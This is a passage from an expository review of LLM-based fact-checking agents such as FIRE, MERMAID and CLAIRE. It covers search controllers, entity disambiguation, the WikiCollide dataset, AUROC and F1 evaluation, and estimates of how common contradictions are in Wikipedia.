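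Controllers that do more than a single pass make more model calls. Pavlíček and colleagues ran the controllers with a fairly small model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters. On average, a single pass took slightly more than one call per claim, the gate between two and three, the ledger about four and a half, and the dependency controller eight to ten. The tool agent took between four and eleven, depending on the claims and on how much text it had to search.

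### FIRE: answer now or search again

Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *FIRE*, reduced the controller to a single choice. Given a claim c, the evidence so far E and the knowledge k that the model acquired in training, the model returns

f(c, E, k) = a verdict, if it is confident; a new search query, if it is not.

E is empty at the start, so the model can give a verdict without searching. If it keeps requesting searches, it eventually reaches a limit and must give a verdict based on whatever it has. The verdict can only be "true" or "false", with no option for "not enough information".

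Acme is an invented company, so a well-calibrated model would start by searching for its founder. It could then search for Mira's birthplace and for Alder, writing each query after reading the previous result. The dependency controller takes the same path, but FIRE does so without a plan or a check on quotations. The call that chooses the next search can also give the verdict, so FIRE does not separate the controller from the verifier.

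FIRE performed slightly better than other fact-checking systems while cutting the average cost of model calls by a factor of 7.6 and of searches by a factor of 16.5. With GPT-4o mini, checking 631 claims cost $0.19 in model calls and $0.44 in searches, or about a tenth of a cent per claim.

Xie and colleagues found that the model tended to repeat its queries, even when told to look for new information. They tried ending the investigation as soon as two consecutive queries or results were nearly identical. On the same 631 claims, this cut the search cost to $0.29 with almost no change in accuracy. They also tried requiring at least one or two searches before a verdict, because the model was sometimes confident without good reason.

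FIRE's method would not work well for contradictions within Wikipedia. A model that remembers Costa's date of birth could correctly call the age claim false without searching, but an editor needs to know which article disagrees. The problem is worse for the Châtellerault claim, which is true. A confident model would say so and stop, without finding the conflicting date of 1492.

Pavlíček and colleagues' stopping rules raise a similar difficulty. The gate stops when there is enough evidence for a verdict, and the three Acme passages are enough to support the claim. CLAIRE's controller could make the same searches, but it would then have to keep looking for conflicting evidence, such as another article that puts Mira's birth in Belgium. A designer could adapt the gate to this task, but it would have to check where a conflict could still be instead of whether the evidence is enough for a verdict.

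The table sets the designs side by side.

| Controller | What it keeps | What the model decides | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | Nothing | Nothing about the search | One search |
| Adaptive gate | The current evidence packet | Whether the evidence is enough, and what is missing | Three rounds of search |
| Question ledger | A list of questions, open or answered | Which questions to ask, and how to follow up the open ones | Three first searches and three follow-ups |
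| Dependency controller | A plan and the answers accepted so far | The answer to each step, with a quotation | Four planned steps |
| Tool agent | Collected passages and working findings | Which operation to run next, and when to finish | Twelve controller calls, six searches |
| FIRE | All evidence so far | A verdict or another query | A maximum number of searches, then a forced verdict |
| CLAIRE | The record of actions | Which of four actions to take | Ten steps, 15 passages per search |

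### Remembering evidence from earlier claims

All of these controllers start each claim from scratch. That is wasteful for Wikipedia, where one passage can yield nine facts about the same person. An agent that checks Costa's age and then his role in the ministry building may look up the same article twice.

*MERMAID* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory that lasts from one claim to the next. One model call first breaks the claim into subject, relation and object, and names its general topic. The subjects and objects serve as labels in the memory. A second model call then runs a ReAct loop of up to five steps, starting with any stored evidence that matches those labels. At the end, the system saves useful new evidence under the same labels, with its source, the search query and the time.

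With GPT-5 mini, the memory reduced searches and other tool calls across five test sets from 1,840 to 948. The reduction depended on how much the claims had in common. On BingCheck, a set of claims from chatbot answers, the calls fell from 159 to 38, but on a set of scientific claims they fell only from 342 to 253.

Accuracy also rose slightly on all five sets, by 0.02 to 0.06 in macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each label, macro-F1 combines the share of the system's answers with that label that are right and the share of the real cases that it finds. It then averages the scores, giving rare and common labels equal weight.

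Cao and colleagues also gave a memory built by GPT-5 mini to a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, and turned off its search tools. Llama's macro-F1 rose from 0.54 to 0.65. But GPT-5 mini had built the memory while checking the same set of claims, so Llama received evidence already gathered for them. The result shows that one model can use another's evidence, though it is less informative about how much a memory helps with new claims.

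In one of their published traces, the agent checks the claim that the film *Pirates of the Caribbean: On Stranger Tides* cost more than $456 million after adjustment for inflation. The memory returns an unrelated item, which the agent ignores. A first search finds two lower figures, about $379 million and $410.6 million. The agent then searches for "inflation adjusted $456M source", and several sources give exactly $456 million. It answers "false" because the claim is that the film cost more than that.

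The verdict matches the label, but the second query is risky. It contains the number being checked, so the search tends to return pages that repeat that number rather than pages that give a different one. An agent looking for contradictions would do better to ask what the film cost, adjusted for inflation, without including the figure.

For Wikipedia, a memory would also need to handle edits. The stored passage on Costa could be out of date a week later, and a report based on it would send an editor to look for a conflict that no longer exists. The system could at least use the time stored with each item to find old passages and fetch them again.

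### Guidance from professional fact-checkers

An agent can also start with advice on how to investigate. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) used the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to turn two fact-checking guides from the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) into instructions for an agent. These instructions, called a "skill", consist of a main file with general directions and reference files on particular tasks, such as judging how credible a source is or comparing independent sources. At each step, the agent picks any files that seem relevant, and the software adds them to its prompt.

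They added the skill to DEFAME, an existing ReAct-style fact-checker, and tested it on 491 AVeriTeC claims with four models. Accuracy rose with all four, by 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points. The smallest gain, with a Qwen model, could be due to chance. With GPT-4o, accuracy went from 70.8% to 74.8%.

Most of the benefit came from better searching. When the agent used the skill only to gather evidence, accuracy rose by 3.0 points with both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Using it for the verdict as well added another 1.0 and 1.8 points, respectively.

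The original agent ran one broad search to check a claim that President Trump had made vaccines voluntary in the United States. It found an order encouraging vaccination and a mandate for the armed forces, and concluded that the evidence conflicted. With the skill, the agent searched separately for Trump's statements and for an executive order. It found that public health is mainly the responsibility of state and local governments, and correctly rejected the claim.

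The form of the advice made a large difference. Giving the agent AFP's original text raised accuracy by only 0.4 points with GPT-4o and 1.2 with GPT-4o mini. Chen and colleagues suggest that the original mixes broad principles with procedures meant for people, while an agent needs specific steps. *LifeMem* also gives its FEVER agent written skills to follow as closely as possible, but it extracts them from past experience. Chen and colleagues preferred human expertise because earlier tests had often found little or no benefit from skills that agents wrote for themselves.

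The extra text increased GPT-4o's input from about 3,000 to 26,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per claim and raised the cost from 1.1 to 7.0 cents. Giving the skill to a cheaper model was better value. GPT-4o mini with the skill reached 74.2% accuracy at 0.4 cents per claim, so it was both cheaper and more accurate than GPT-4o without the skill.

CLAIRE would need a different guide, because much of AFP's advice is about sources and quotations on the open web and all of CLAIRE's evidence comes from one encyclopedia. A useful entry might have the controller check an age against a date of birth, or leave a disputed number out of its query.

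Such a guide would also need to cover rounding, because strict advice can turn a right answer into a wrong one. One AVeriTeC claim is that 52% of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas. The original agent found estimates of 53–54%, including one for 2022, and accepted the claim, in agreement with the human label. With the skill, the agent looked for official statistics for 2020, found only a speech that gave the 52% figure without a source, and answered "not enough information".

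## Clarifying entities and explaining concepts

Two of the controller's four actions provide context instead of looking for contradictions. `clarify_entity` distinguishes people, places and events with similar names, and `explain` gives background on an unfamiliar term. Semnani and colleagues added them after finding that search results alone could confuse users who did not know the subject. The verifier also receives the text these actions produce, which can change the score.

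### What each action does

For `clarify_entity`, the system retrieves ten Wikipedia documents and gives them to the language model along with the passage the claim came from. The model then writes a paragraph on how similarly named entities differ. Its instructions list typical mix-ups, such as people who share a surname, namesakes from different periods, and recurring events like the Olympics.

`explain` does not search. The model receives the term and the source passage, and writes an explanation from what it learned in training. The controller might use it to get the tie-break rules in tennis before comparing two accounts of a match. If the term has several meanings, the model is supposed to list all the plausible ones.

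The prompts for both actions include a worked example about the same name, Infanta Amalia. In the `clarify_entity` example, the query is about members of the Spanish royal family named Amalia and comes with five search results. The resulting report distinguishes Infanta Amalia (1834–1905) from Infanta Maria Amalia (1779–1798), using dates that anyone can check against those results.

The `explain` example defines "infanta" as a title for daughters of a monarch who are not heir apparent. That definition does not fit this Amalia, whose father was a king's younger brother. The action retrieves no documents, so it would not catch the mistake. A verifier that relied on the definition could treat an ordinary sentence about Infanta Amalia as an error.

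An editor who doubts a clarification can therefore check it against the ten documents, although the example reports do not cite individual passages. A summary can also be wrong even when its sources are right. An explanation has no sources to check. The lack of sources matters little for the rules of tennis, which a model is likely to explain correctly, but it matters more for an obscure title or a local custom.

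Explanations could still prevent some false alarms. One editor who tried CLAIRE complained that it treated Georgian and Palladian architecture as mutually exclusive, and so flagged a whole list of American buildings. A short explanation of the two styles would have made clear that a building can be both. But the controller has to request the explanation, and is unlikely to if it already treats the styles as incompatible.

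### What a clarification may decide

A passage contradicts a claim only if it is about the same thing as the claim and says something incompatible about it. The verifier may use clarifications to decide whether the passage and the claim are about the same thing, but not to decide whether they are incompatible.

The verifier's prompt includes an example of how a clarification can change the verdict, even though it doesn't count as evidence for or against the claim. The claim is that the capital of Thailand is Bangkok, and a document gives the capital as Krung Thep Maha Nakhon, the city's Thai name. The suggested inconsistency score is between 0.2 and 0.4 without a clarification, and 0 with a clarification that both names refer to the same city.

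A clarification such as "These are two different people" can instead move a claim from a high score to a low one, by making a conflicting passage irrelevant. Clarifications can therefore still decide verdicts under the rule, which only stops the verifier from comparing a fact in a clarification, such as a birth year, with the claim.

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity, where one name could refer to several entities ("Obama" for Barack or Michelle), from variability, where one entity has several names. The instructions for `clarify_entity` mainly address ambiguity, but Bangkok is a case of variability. The verifier's prompt also treats variability inconsistently. In another of its examples, two English translations of what is probably the same Korean song title get a score of around 0.8, far above the score for Bangkok.

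### The Jonathan Browning case

One published WikiCollide example depends on telling people apart. The claim "Jonathan Browning was born in 1859" comes from the article on the American gun designer John Browning. According to the source passage, by 1882 the family company employed the half-brothers of John and his brother Matthew, including "Jonathan (1859–1939)".

A search for the name finds several people other than the man in the claim. Jonathan Browning the inventor, also an American gunmaker, lived from 1805 to 1879. Another Jonathan Browning is a British car executive born in 1959, a century after the date in the claim. A third is an interior designer.

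The inventor is easy to mistake for the man in the claim because his name, trade and family all match. But his article lists John and Matthew among his 22 children, so he is their father and cannot be their half-brother. The man in the claim is his son, Jonathan Edmund Browning. None of the evidence from other articles gives the son's birth year, and the label is "not enough information".

These three clarifications are invented, but they show how the wording could affect the result:

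| Clarification | What the verifier could do with the 1805 birth date | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "Jonathan Browning (1805–1879) was an American gunmaker whose sons founded the Browning company." | Treat it as a conflicting date for the man in the claim | False report |
| "Jonathan Browning may be a gunmaker born in 1805, an interior designer, or a car executive born in 1959." | Pick the gunmaker as the closest match | False report |
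| "The claim is about a half-brother of John and Matthew Browning. The gunmaker born in 1805 was their father." | Set it aside, because it belongs to another man | No report |

Everything in the first clarification is true, but it causes a false report because it leaves out the man in the claim. The second has the same omission. The instructions for `clarify_entity` make this omission easy because they ask for the differences between entities "in the search results", and the half-brother appears only in the source passage. The model also receives that passage, but it could follow the instructions closely and still leave him out.

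`explain` would be a poor choice here because a model working from memory would probably describe the best-known gunmaker named Jonathan Browning, who is the father.

The rule permits the third clarification, which uses a family relationship to tell the two men apart and does not confirm that the son was born in 1859. If the clarification added that date, the verifier could not count the date as support for the claim.

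### Can a model follow the rule?

The rule is hard to follow because reports on similar names usually identify people by their dates. The verifier has to use "1805–1879" to recognise the father, but not as evidence about the claim. Semnani and colleagues did not test separately whether it manages this, and experiments on related tasks give some reason to doubt that it does.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one version of the prompt, they added a random score below the pass mark of 4 and presented it as the result of an earlier evaluation. Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings on average when they saw this score. The drop was 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The researchers tested a warning to disregard the earlier score on one combination of model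 and task, and it did not reduce the effect. A warning did improve accuracy in a separate classification experiment.

The comparison is loose because a clarification is not an earlier verdict. CLAIRE's rule is more demanding in one respect, because the verifier must use part of the text and disregard the rest.

Models also have trouble ignoring a whole passage. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first established each model's beliefs, then asked multiple-choice questions, some based on the conflicting passages in WikiContradict. They told the models to answer only from their own knowledge and ignore an accompanying passage. GPT-5.2 gave the expected answer 89.2% of the time when the passage supported it, but only 33.7% when the passage plausibly supported another answer. With an implausible passage, the figure was 71.8%. Even a wrong clarification about a real person will nearly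 always be plausible.

When the models were given the reverse instruction, to rely only on the passage, their own beliefs still influenced their answers. This limits how much the rule can help with `explain`. In CLAIRE the same model writes the explanation and scores the claim, so a mistaken belief in an explanation may affect the score even if the verifier disregards the explanation.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which models given a wrong reference answer often ignored it, and concludes that the influence of supplied information depends on the task and on the form of the information. One could easily test this influence directly in CLAIRE by putting a false birth year into a clarification, leaving the documents unchanged, and seeing whether the score changes.

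### How much the two actions help

Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE with both actions, with one, and with neither, using GPT-4o and the 477 facts in WikiCollide's validation set, the half meant for development. They describe the result in terms of F1, but their chart shows AUROC, the measure from the reranking test above (how often an inconsistent fact outscores a consistent one).

| Actions available besides search and report | AUROC |
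|---|---|
| Neither | 0.78 |
| `explain` only | 0.77 |
| `clarify_entity` only | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.81 |

Most of the improvement seems to come from `clarify_entity`, which adds two points alone and four when `explain` is already available. Adding `explain` lowers the result by a point alone and raises it by a point when `clarify_entity` is already available. There is therefore no clear evidence that `explain` helps detection, though it may still help people who read the report.

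Even the gain from `clarify_entity` is uncertain. The set has 135 inconsistent and 342 consistent facts, which gives each AUROC near 0.80 a standard error of roughly 0.025. Differences between versions have smaller standard errors because all four used the same facts, but a gap of one point is still very weak evidence of a real difference. Each figure also comes from a single run with a single model.

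The labels may also slightly favour the full system. The annotators saw CLAIRE's findings, including its clarifications, so a misleading clarification could have pushed the label and the score in the same direction. Each clarification also uses one of the controller's ten steps, leaving one fewer for searching, so the comparison measures the net effect of gaining a clarification and losing a search.

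Even with `clarify_entity`, CLAIRE frequently confused different entities with the same name and flagged contradictions that did not exist, as did all the other systems Semnani and colleagues tested. They do not report how many of these errors occurred, or how often the controller requested no clarification, the clarification was wrong, or the verifier disregarded it. Each of these failures would need a different fix. If the controller often fails to request one, for example, the software could run `clarify_entity` automatically whenever a conflicting passage concerns a person.

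Newer models can distinguish people who share a name very well when they have the right facts. In *When Names Cross Scripts*, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested five models on pairs of names from historical sources on the Mongol world. In five of the pairs, two different people had identically written names. For example, only dates, family ties and political setting distinguish the two people named Oghul Qaimish. From the names alone, the models got none of the 25 decisions on these pairs right. With a sourced description of each person, they got 24 right and declined to answer the other.

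The models differed in how they handled missing evidence. On the full set of 316 test pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to decide 95.9% of the time when it had only the names. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, always gave an answer and was right 67.1% of the time. Qwen also correctly separated ten pairs of people when it had only their descriptions, but treated each pair as one person once the names were added.

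The Browning case has the kind of evidence that worked in this experiment. The source passage gives the half-brother's dates and family ties, and the inventor's article gives the father's. A current model might well handle the case better than GPT-4o did in 2024. But Chen and Zhang supplied the right description for each name, whereas CLAIRE has to find the relevant passages first.

### Other ways to disambiguate

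*Verify-in-the-Graph* (Pham, Nguyen and Bui, 2025) describes VeGraph, a system that uses the structure of a claim to identify the entities it leaves unnamed. A model splits the claim into short statements of the form subject, relation, object. Each person or thing that the claim describes but doesn't name becomes an unknown, such as X₀. The model writes a question to identify the unknown, searches Wikipedia, and puts the answer into every statement where X₀ appears. If a question fails, the model tries another based on different details, for up to five rounds. It then checks the remaining statements.

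One of their examples is a claim that the actress who made her drama film debut in *Friday Night Lights* also starred in a 2014 crime thriller directed by McG. The model asked who had made her debut in the first film and got Connie Britton instead of Amber Heard, the correct answer. After an error like this, the system checks the rest of the claim against the wrong actress's career. CLAIRE adds a clarification alongside the claim instead of rewriting it, so the verifier has some chance of disregarding a mistaken clarification.

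With Llama 3 70B, VeGraph reached a macro-F1 of 73.9 out of 100 on FEVEROUS claims that require disambiguation. ProgramFC, an earlier system that plans its steps in advance, scored 67.1 in one run and 71.9 with five runs combined. On FEVEROUS claims that mainly require combining several articles, VeGraph scored 59.4, lower than the 64.3 ProgramFC reached in a single run.

Repeated disambiguation helped mainly on the more complex claims in HoVer, a test set of Wikipedia claims that take two, three or four linked pieces of evidence to check. Going from one round to five raised VeGraph's macro-F1 by 3.8 points on claims that need three or four pieces, but by only 0.6 on claims that need two. On claims that need four pieces, VeGraph made about ten model calls per claim, twice as many as ProgramFC. About 30% of its requests to identify an entity still failed. Pham and colleagues examined 50 wrong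 verdicts at each of three levels of difficulty and traced between 37% and 53% of the errors at each level to disambiguation.

These results are little evidence of how well VeGraph handles namesakes, because the entities it calls "ambiguous" are mostly unnamed. It would probably not treat "Jonathan Browning" as an unknown, since he already has a name. Describing him instead as "a half-brother of John and Matthew Browning" would get around that, but VeGraph labels a claim "refutes" if it cannot identify an entity after five rounds. In a search for contradictions, this would produce a false report whenever the other articles do not mention the person.

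Systems that build databases of facts from language models handle missing people better. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) gives every entity an identifier and a short description, which keeps facts about the city of Munich separate from those about the 2005 film *Munich*. When a name comes up, the model compares it with the closest existing entries and picks a match, marks the entity as new, or abstains. A prompt in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) likewise ends its list of candidates with "None of above". The half-brother's case calls for this option. It would also make CLAIRE's rule easier to follow, because "none of these" gives the verifier no birth year to misuse.

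Staliūnaitė and Vlachos (2025) argue in *DIS2DIS* that when a claim remains ambiguous, a system should explain the ambiguity instead of predicting a verdict on which people disagree. CLAIRE could do something similar for reviewers. In the Browning case, it could usefully note that the 1805 date belongs to the father and that the search found no other birth year for the son.

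## From evidence to a score: accuracy and base rates

CLAIRE's controller may have collected more than a hundred passages and a few clarifications by the time it stops. The verifier then turns them into one number, the inconsistency score.

### How the verifier scores a claim

One contradicting document is enough for a high score, however many others support the claim. For example, if a claim gives the date 1515 and an infobox gives 1492, the score is high even if another article also gives 1515.

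The model first restates the claim, then writes an analysis that points out any conflicting documents, and finally gives the score. For Lúcio Costa's age, an analysis that identifies his date of birth and repeats the calculation should lead to a score close to 1.

Five worked examples in the prompt show roughly how to use the scale. In one, the claim is that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand and a document names Phuket instead, so the suggested score is 0.8 to 0.9. In another, the claim is that stress is harmful to health and a document describes stress as necessary for growth. The score is 0 because the claim is about chronic stress and the document is about short-term stress.

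The prompt is not entirely clear about what the scores mean. It reserves 1 for a claim that a document directly contradicts, yet the Phuket document does this and gets less than 1. A middle score can mean either uncertainty or partial conflict. For example, a claim might get 0.5 because it is unclear whether two passages concern the same Jonathan Browning, or because two figures differ only slightly. A reviewer would handle these cases differently and has to read the analysis to tell them apart.

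The score is also only a number that the model writes at the end of its answer, not a measured probability. Semnani and colleagues tested how well the scores rank facts, but did not test whether about 80% of the facts with a score of 0.8 are inconsistent.

### What a score adds to a yes or no

A score lets editors with limited time check the most likely conflicts first, and it lets each project choose its own cutoff. A higher cutoff reduces false alarms, which waste reviewers' time, but leaves more contradictions unnoticed. A project with many volunteers might check everything that scores above 0.3, while one with few volunteers might check only what scores above 0.9.

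AUROC suits this use because it doesn't depend on a particular cutoff. Suppose two inconsistent facts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two consistent facts score 0.6 and 0.1. The inconsistent fact has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. If every score above 0.5 is replaced with 1 and every other score with 0, one pair is still in the right order, one is in the wrong order, and two are ties, which each count as half a correct pair. The AUROC falls to 50%, the same as guessing.

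A milder version of this happened when Semnani and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. With the same prompt, o3-mini rarely gave a score between 0.1 and 0.9. The table shows results on WikiCollide's validation set, including those for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of contradictions found.

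| Model running CLAIRE | AUROC | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.9 | 67.4 | 76.5 |
| o3-mini | 68.1 | 54.6 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.5 | 43.9 | 69.0 |

GPT-4o and o3-mini have almost the same accuracy but make different errors. According to approximate counts derived from the published accuracy and F1, GPT-4o flagged 209 of the 477 facts, 116 of them correctly, and missed 19 of the 135 contradictions. o3-mini flagged 114, 68 of them correctly, and missed 67 contradictions.

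Lowering the cutoff would recover few of those 67 missed contradictions, because o3-mini gave most of them scores near 0, just like the consistent facts. A system that made the same errors but could only answer yes or no would have an AUROC of about 68.5, so o3-mini's scores added almost no information beyond a yes or no.

Clustering doesn't explain the whole gap. When o3-mini judged the results of a single search instead of a full investigation, its AUROC was 77.0. Its scores were apparently no more informative there, since the same calculation gives 77.7 for a plain yes or no. But it flagged about 203 facts and missed only 24 contradictions. Something about the full agent made o3-mini flag far fewer facts, and nobody has established what.

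The calculation also weakens the general case for scores. Reducing GPT-4o's answers to yes or no at a cutoff of 0.5 would have given an AUROC of about 79.4, so the finer gradations added only about 1.5 points. The gradations may still help a reviewer who has time to check only the most likely conflicts, but Semnani and colleagues do not report how accurate the highest scores were.

### How Semnani and colleagues built WikiCollide

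Contradictions are rare, so annotators working through a random sample would spend nearly all their time on consistent facts. Semnani and colleagues therefore took 89,300 facts from 10,000 passages in Wikipedia's "vital articles" and used their GPT-4o mini filter to narrow them to 1,880 (2.1%). People then discarded the facts that misrepresented their source, labelled the remaining 955, and found 331 of them (34.7%) inconsistent.

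The researchers labelled some of the facts themselves and paid 17 annotators to label the rest. The annotators were all native English speakers with graduate degrees who had passed a test on ten facts, and they took an average of 6.5 minutes per fact.

Each annotator started from a report with the evidence CLAIRE's controller had collected and two arguments by GPT-4o, one that the fact was inconsistent and one that it was consistent. One claim was that Half Dome, in Yosemite National Park, rises 4,800 feet above the valley floor. Two passages from other articles give 4,737 feet. GPT-4o described the difference as a mismatch in one argument and as a minor rounding error in the other. The published explanation calls it a mismatch, which seems right, since 4,737 rounds to 4,700 to the nearest hundred.

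### How the selection shapes the results

The weaker system used as a filter for WikiCollide had already wrongly flagged each of the dataset's 624 consistent facts, often presumably because of a rounded figure, a namesake or a missing date. Any detector will raise more false alarms on these facts than on typical sentences from Wikipedia, particularly if it resembles the filter. Like the filter, all the systems that Semnani and colleagues tested retrieve passages and have a language model compare them with the fact.

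The inconsistent facts in WikiCollide are probably easier to detect than the average inconsistency in Wikipedia, because GPT-4o mini had already flagged a conflict for each one after a simple search. A system can therefore find a high share of them and still miss many of the contradictions in Wikipedia.

Semnani and colleagues' filter seems to have discarded many real contradictions, although they describe it as having high recall, meaning that it should let most of them through. They estimate that contradictions affect 3.3% of all facts in Wikipedia. At that rate, the 89,300 facts would include about 2,900 contradictions, more than the 1,880 facts that the filter kept and almost nine times the 331 in the dataset. Even the low end of their estimate, 1.6%, would give about 1,400. Some of the gap may have other causes. Vital articles may differ from the rest of Wikipedia, and some real contradictions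 will have dropped out because GPT-4o had worded the fact badly.

The labels may also favour CLAIRE, since it supplied the annotators' evidence. If its search missed a conflicting page, its failure to find the contradiction was probably scored as correct. This matters most when comparing CLAIRE with systems that search differently.

A result on WikiCollide therefore measures how well a system separates real contradictions from lookalikes. This helps in comparing systems, but it doesn't predict how many of a system's reports will be right when it checks ordinary articles.

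### CLAIRE's results

On the 478 facts in the test half of WikiCollide, CLAIRE with GPT-4o reached an accuracy of 69.3%, an F1 of 69.6 and an AUROC of 75.1. Its accuracy and AUROC were only slightly higher than those of simpler systems. Labelling every fact consistent would have given an accuracy of 59.0%, and labelling every fact inconsistent would have given an F1 of 58.2.

Accuracy and F1 again imply the approximate counts:

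| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 196 inconsistent facts | 168 | 28 |
| 282 consistent facts | 119 | 163 |

CLAIRE found about 86% of the contradictions, but it also flagged 42% of the consistent facts. Roughly 59% of its flags were right.

The AUROC on the test set is 5.8 points lower than on the validation set. Some drop is normal, since researchers use a validation set to make choices about the system, and those choices tend to fit that set slightly too well. Chance may also have contributed, because the difference is only about 1.7 times its standard error. The share of inconsistent facts also differs, at 28.3% in the validation half and 41.0% in the test half. A random split would produce a gap that large far less than once in a thousand tries. AUROC doesn't depend on this share, but the halves may also differ in difficulty.

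All of CLAIRE's figures come from single runs. Semnani and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to zero, but this doesn't guarantee the same answer every time. When Pavlíček and colleagues sent a model the same 293 requests twice, also at temperature zero, it gave a different verdict on 20 of them the second time. Eleven of these changes were from right to wrong or the reverse, but they nearly cancelled out, so accuracy moved by only one claim on each of the three datasets. Their model was much smaller than GPT-4o, so the numbers don't carry over to it. Still, CLAIRE's averages are probably more stable than its score for any one claim, and a score near the cutoff could easily cross it in another run.

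### Newer models

The WikiCollide figures are for a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, a Llama model from 2024 and o3-mini from early 2025. Newer models would very likely do better, but there seem to be no published results for them. Mistakes in the labels limit how high any model could score.

The nearest evidence comes from a different task. In *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, Bayer (2025) asked GPT-5, with extended thinking turned on, to find at least one error in the featured article on Wikipedia's main page every day for a month. Featured articles have passed a review for accuracy and make up about 0.1% of the encyclopedia. Bayer, who has made more than 50,000 Wikipedia edits, checked each reported error and confirmed at least one in 28 of the 31 articles. He confirmed 38 of the 56 reported errors (68%) and rejected 13. The other five were inconclusive or did not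 apply.

Some of these errors were contradictions within one article. In the article on the New York skyscraper 70 Pine Street, the infobox gave 70 floors, while the opening text called it a 67-storey building. Apparent vandalism in 2020 had introduced the wrong number. GPT-5 also flagged an inflation figure as missing from the same infobox, but the figure displayed correctly for Bayer, so the model had probably received a faulty copy of the page.

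The 68% is not comparable with CLAIRE's results. GPT-5 could use the whole web, looked for errors of any kind, and could choose the weakest statement in a long article, whereas CLAIRE has to judge whichever fact it receives. The request for "at least one error" also pushed GPT-5 to report something even when it found nothing serious. Only one person checked the answers.

### How common contradictions are

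To estimate how many of Wikipedia's facts are inconsistent, Semnani and colleagues needed a sample that nobody had filtered. They first calculated how many facts to check, using a standard formula:

n = z² × p(1 − p) / E²

Here z is 2.576 for 99% confidence, p is the expected rate, and E is the margin of error. They set p to 0.5, which gives the largest sample, and E to 0.05. The required sample is then 664 facts, and they took 700 at random from Wikipedia articles.

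CLAIRE flagged 44 of the 700, and people confirmed that 23 were inconsistent, which is 3.3% of the 700. The margin of error shrinks when the rate is far from one half. Here it is 2.576 × √(0.033 × 0.967 / 700), or 1.7 points, which gives a range of 1.6% to 5.0%. A margin of five points would have been useless for so low a rate.

Semnani and colleagues call 3.3% a lower bound because people checked only the 44 flagged facts. The count misses any contradictions among the other 656, and any that appeared only within the fact's own article, which CLAIRE doesn't search. If CLAIRE found 86% of the contradictions, as it did on the test set, the true rate would be about 3.8%. It may well be higher, since the contradictions in WikiCollide are probably easier to find than average.

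Another sample of 700 might have produced 15 confirmed contradictions or 30. The researchers extrapolate their range to between 37.6 and 121.9 million inconsistent facts in English Wikipedia. The "at least 80 million" in the title of Bayer's review is the middle of that range, not a statistical lower bound, so "at least 37.6 million" would be more cautious.

These numbers count every fact that conflicts with another, including the correct side of each conflict. The number of errors could easily be only half the number of inconsistent facts, or lower where several articles repeat the correct version.

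Even so, a rate of 3.3% matters because articles contain so many facts. An article with 100 facts would have about three inconsistent ones on average. If contradictions were spread evenly, about 96% of such articles would contain at least one.

Semnani and colleagues applied the same method to two datasets that researchers had built from Wikipedia. For FEVEROUS, they got the 7.3% mentioned earlier, with a margin of 0.5 points. The rate may be higher partly because the claims are longer. The Châtellerault claim, for example, combines a person, a title and a year, and a conflict over any of them would count as a contradiction. The margin is surprisingly narrow, since the formula used for the 700 facts would require a sample of about 18,000 claims, and so more than a thousand confirmed contradictions, to reach it.

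The other dataset, AmbigQA, contains questions that its designers intended to have unique answers within Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues turned the questions and answers into statements and found that 4.0% (±1.1) of them conflicted with another Wikipedia passage. A question-answering system that found the other passage could be marked wrong even though its answer came from Wikipedia.

### The figures by subject

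Semnani and colleagues also break down the inconsistencies by subject, and these figures are hard to reconcile with the 3.3%. Their chart has ten categories:

| Subject | Potentially inconsistent claims |
|---|---|
| History | 17.7% |
| Everyday life | 16.9% |
| Society and social sciences | 14.3% |
| People | 11.3% |
| Geography | 10.8% |
| Physical sciences | 10.2% |
| Biology | 9.7% |
| Technology | 9.4% |
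| Philosophy and religion | 9.4% |
| Mathematics | 5.6% |

The ten percentages add up to 115.3%, so they cannot be shares of a single total. The researchers describe them as rates, which would mean that 17.7% of the facts in history articles are potentially inconsistent. But all ten figures are above the overall rate of 3.3%, and an overall rate has to lie between the lowest and highest rates of its parts.

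The word "potentially" suggests the chart counts every fact CLAIRE flagged, including the false alarms. The overall rate would then be 44 out of 700, or 6.3%, and only mathematics has a rate below that. For the ten rates to average 6.3%, mathematics would have to supply more than 80% of the sample, which choosing articles at random would not produce. Some facts may belong to several categories, which could explain part of the discrepancy. The chart may also come from a different set of facts.

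The order of the subjects is weak evidence, because forty-four flagged facts spread over ten categories average about four in each, too few to rank them. Semnani and colleagues conclude that subjects with a lot of narrative are more prone to inconsistency than precise technical ones. This is plausible, but so is the simpler explanation that history offers more chances for a conflict, since many articles may describe the same battle or ruler and few repeat the same theorem.

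One of their examples also blurs the difference between a contradiction and an error. They object to the claim that London's population doubled between 1800 and 1820 because population estimates do not support it. That is a good reason to think the claim is false, but under the formal definition the claim is inconsistent only if another passage in Wikipedia contradicts it.

### Why rare contradictions make false alarms so common

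In the test half of WikiCollide, 41% of the facts are inconsistent. In Wikipedia as a whole the figure is perhaps 3.3%, and this changes what a flag is worth. If a system flags a share r of the inconsistent facts and a share f of the consistent ones, and a share p of all facts are inconsistent, then the share of flags that are correct is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

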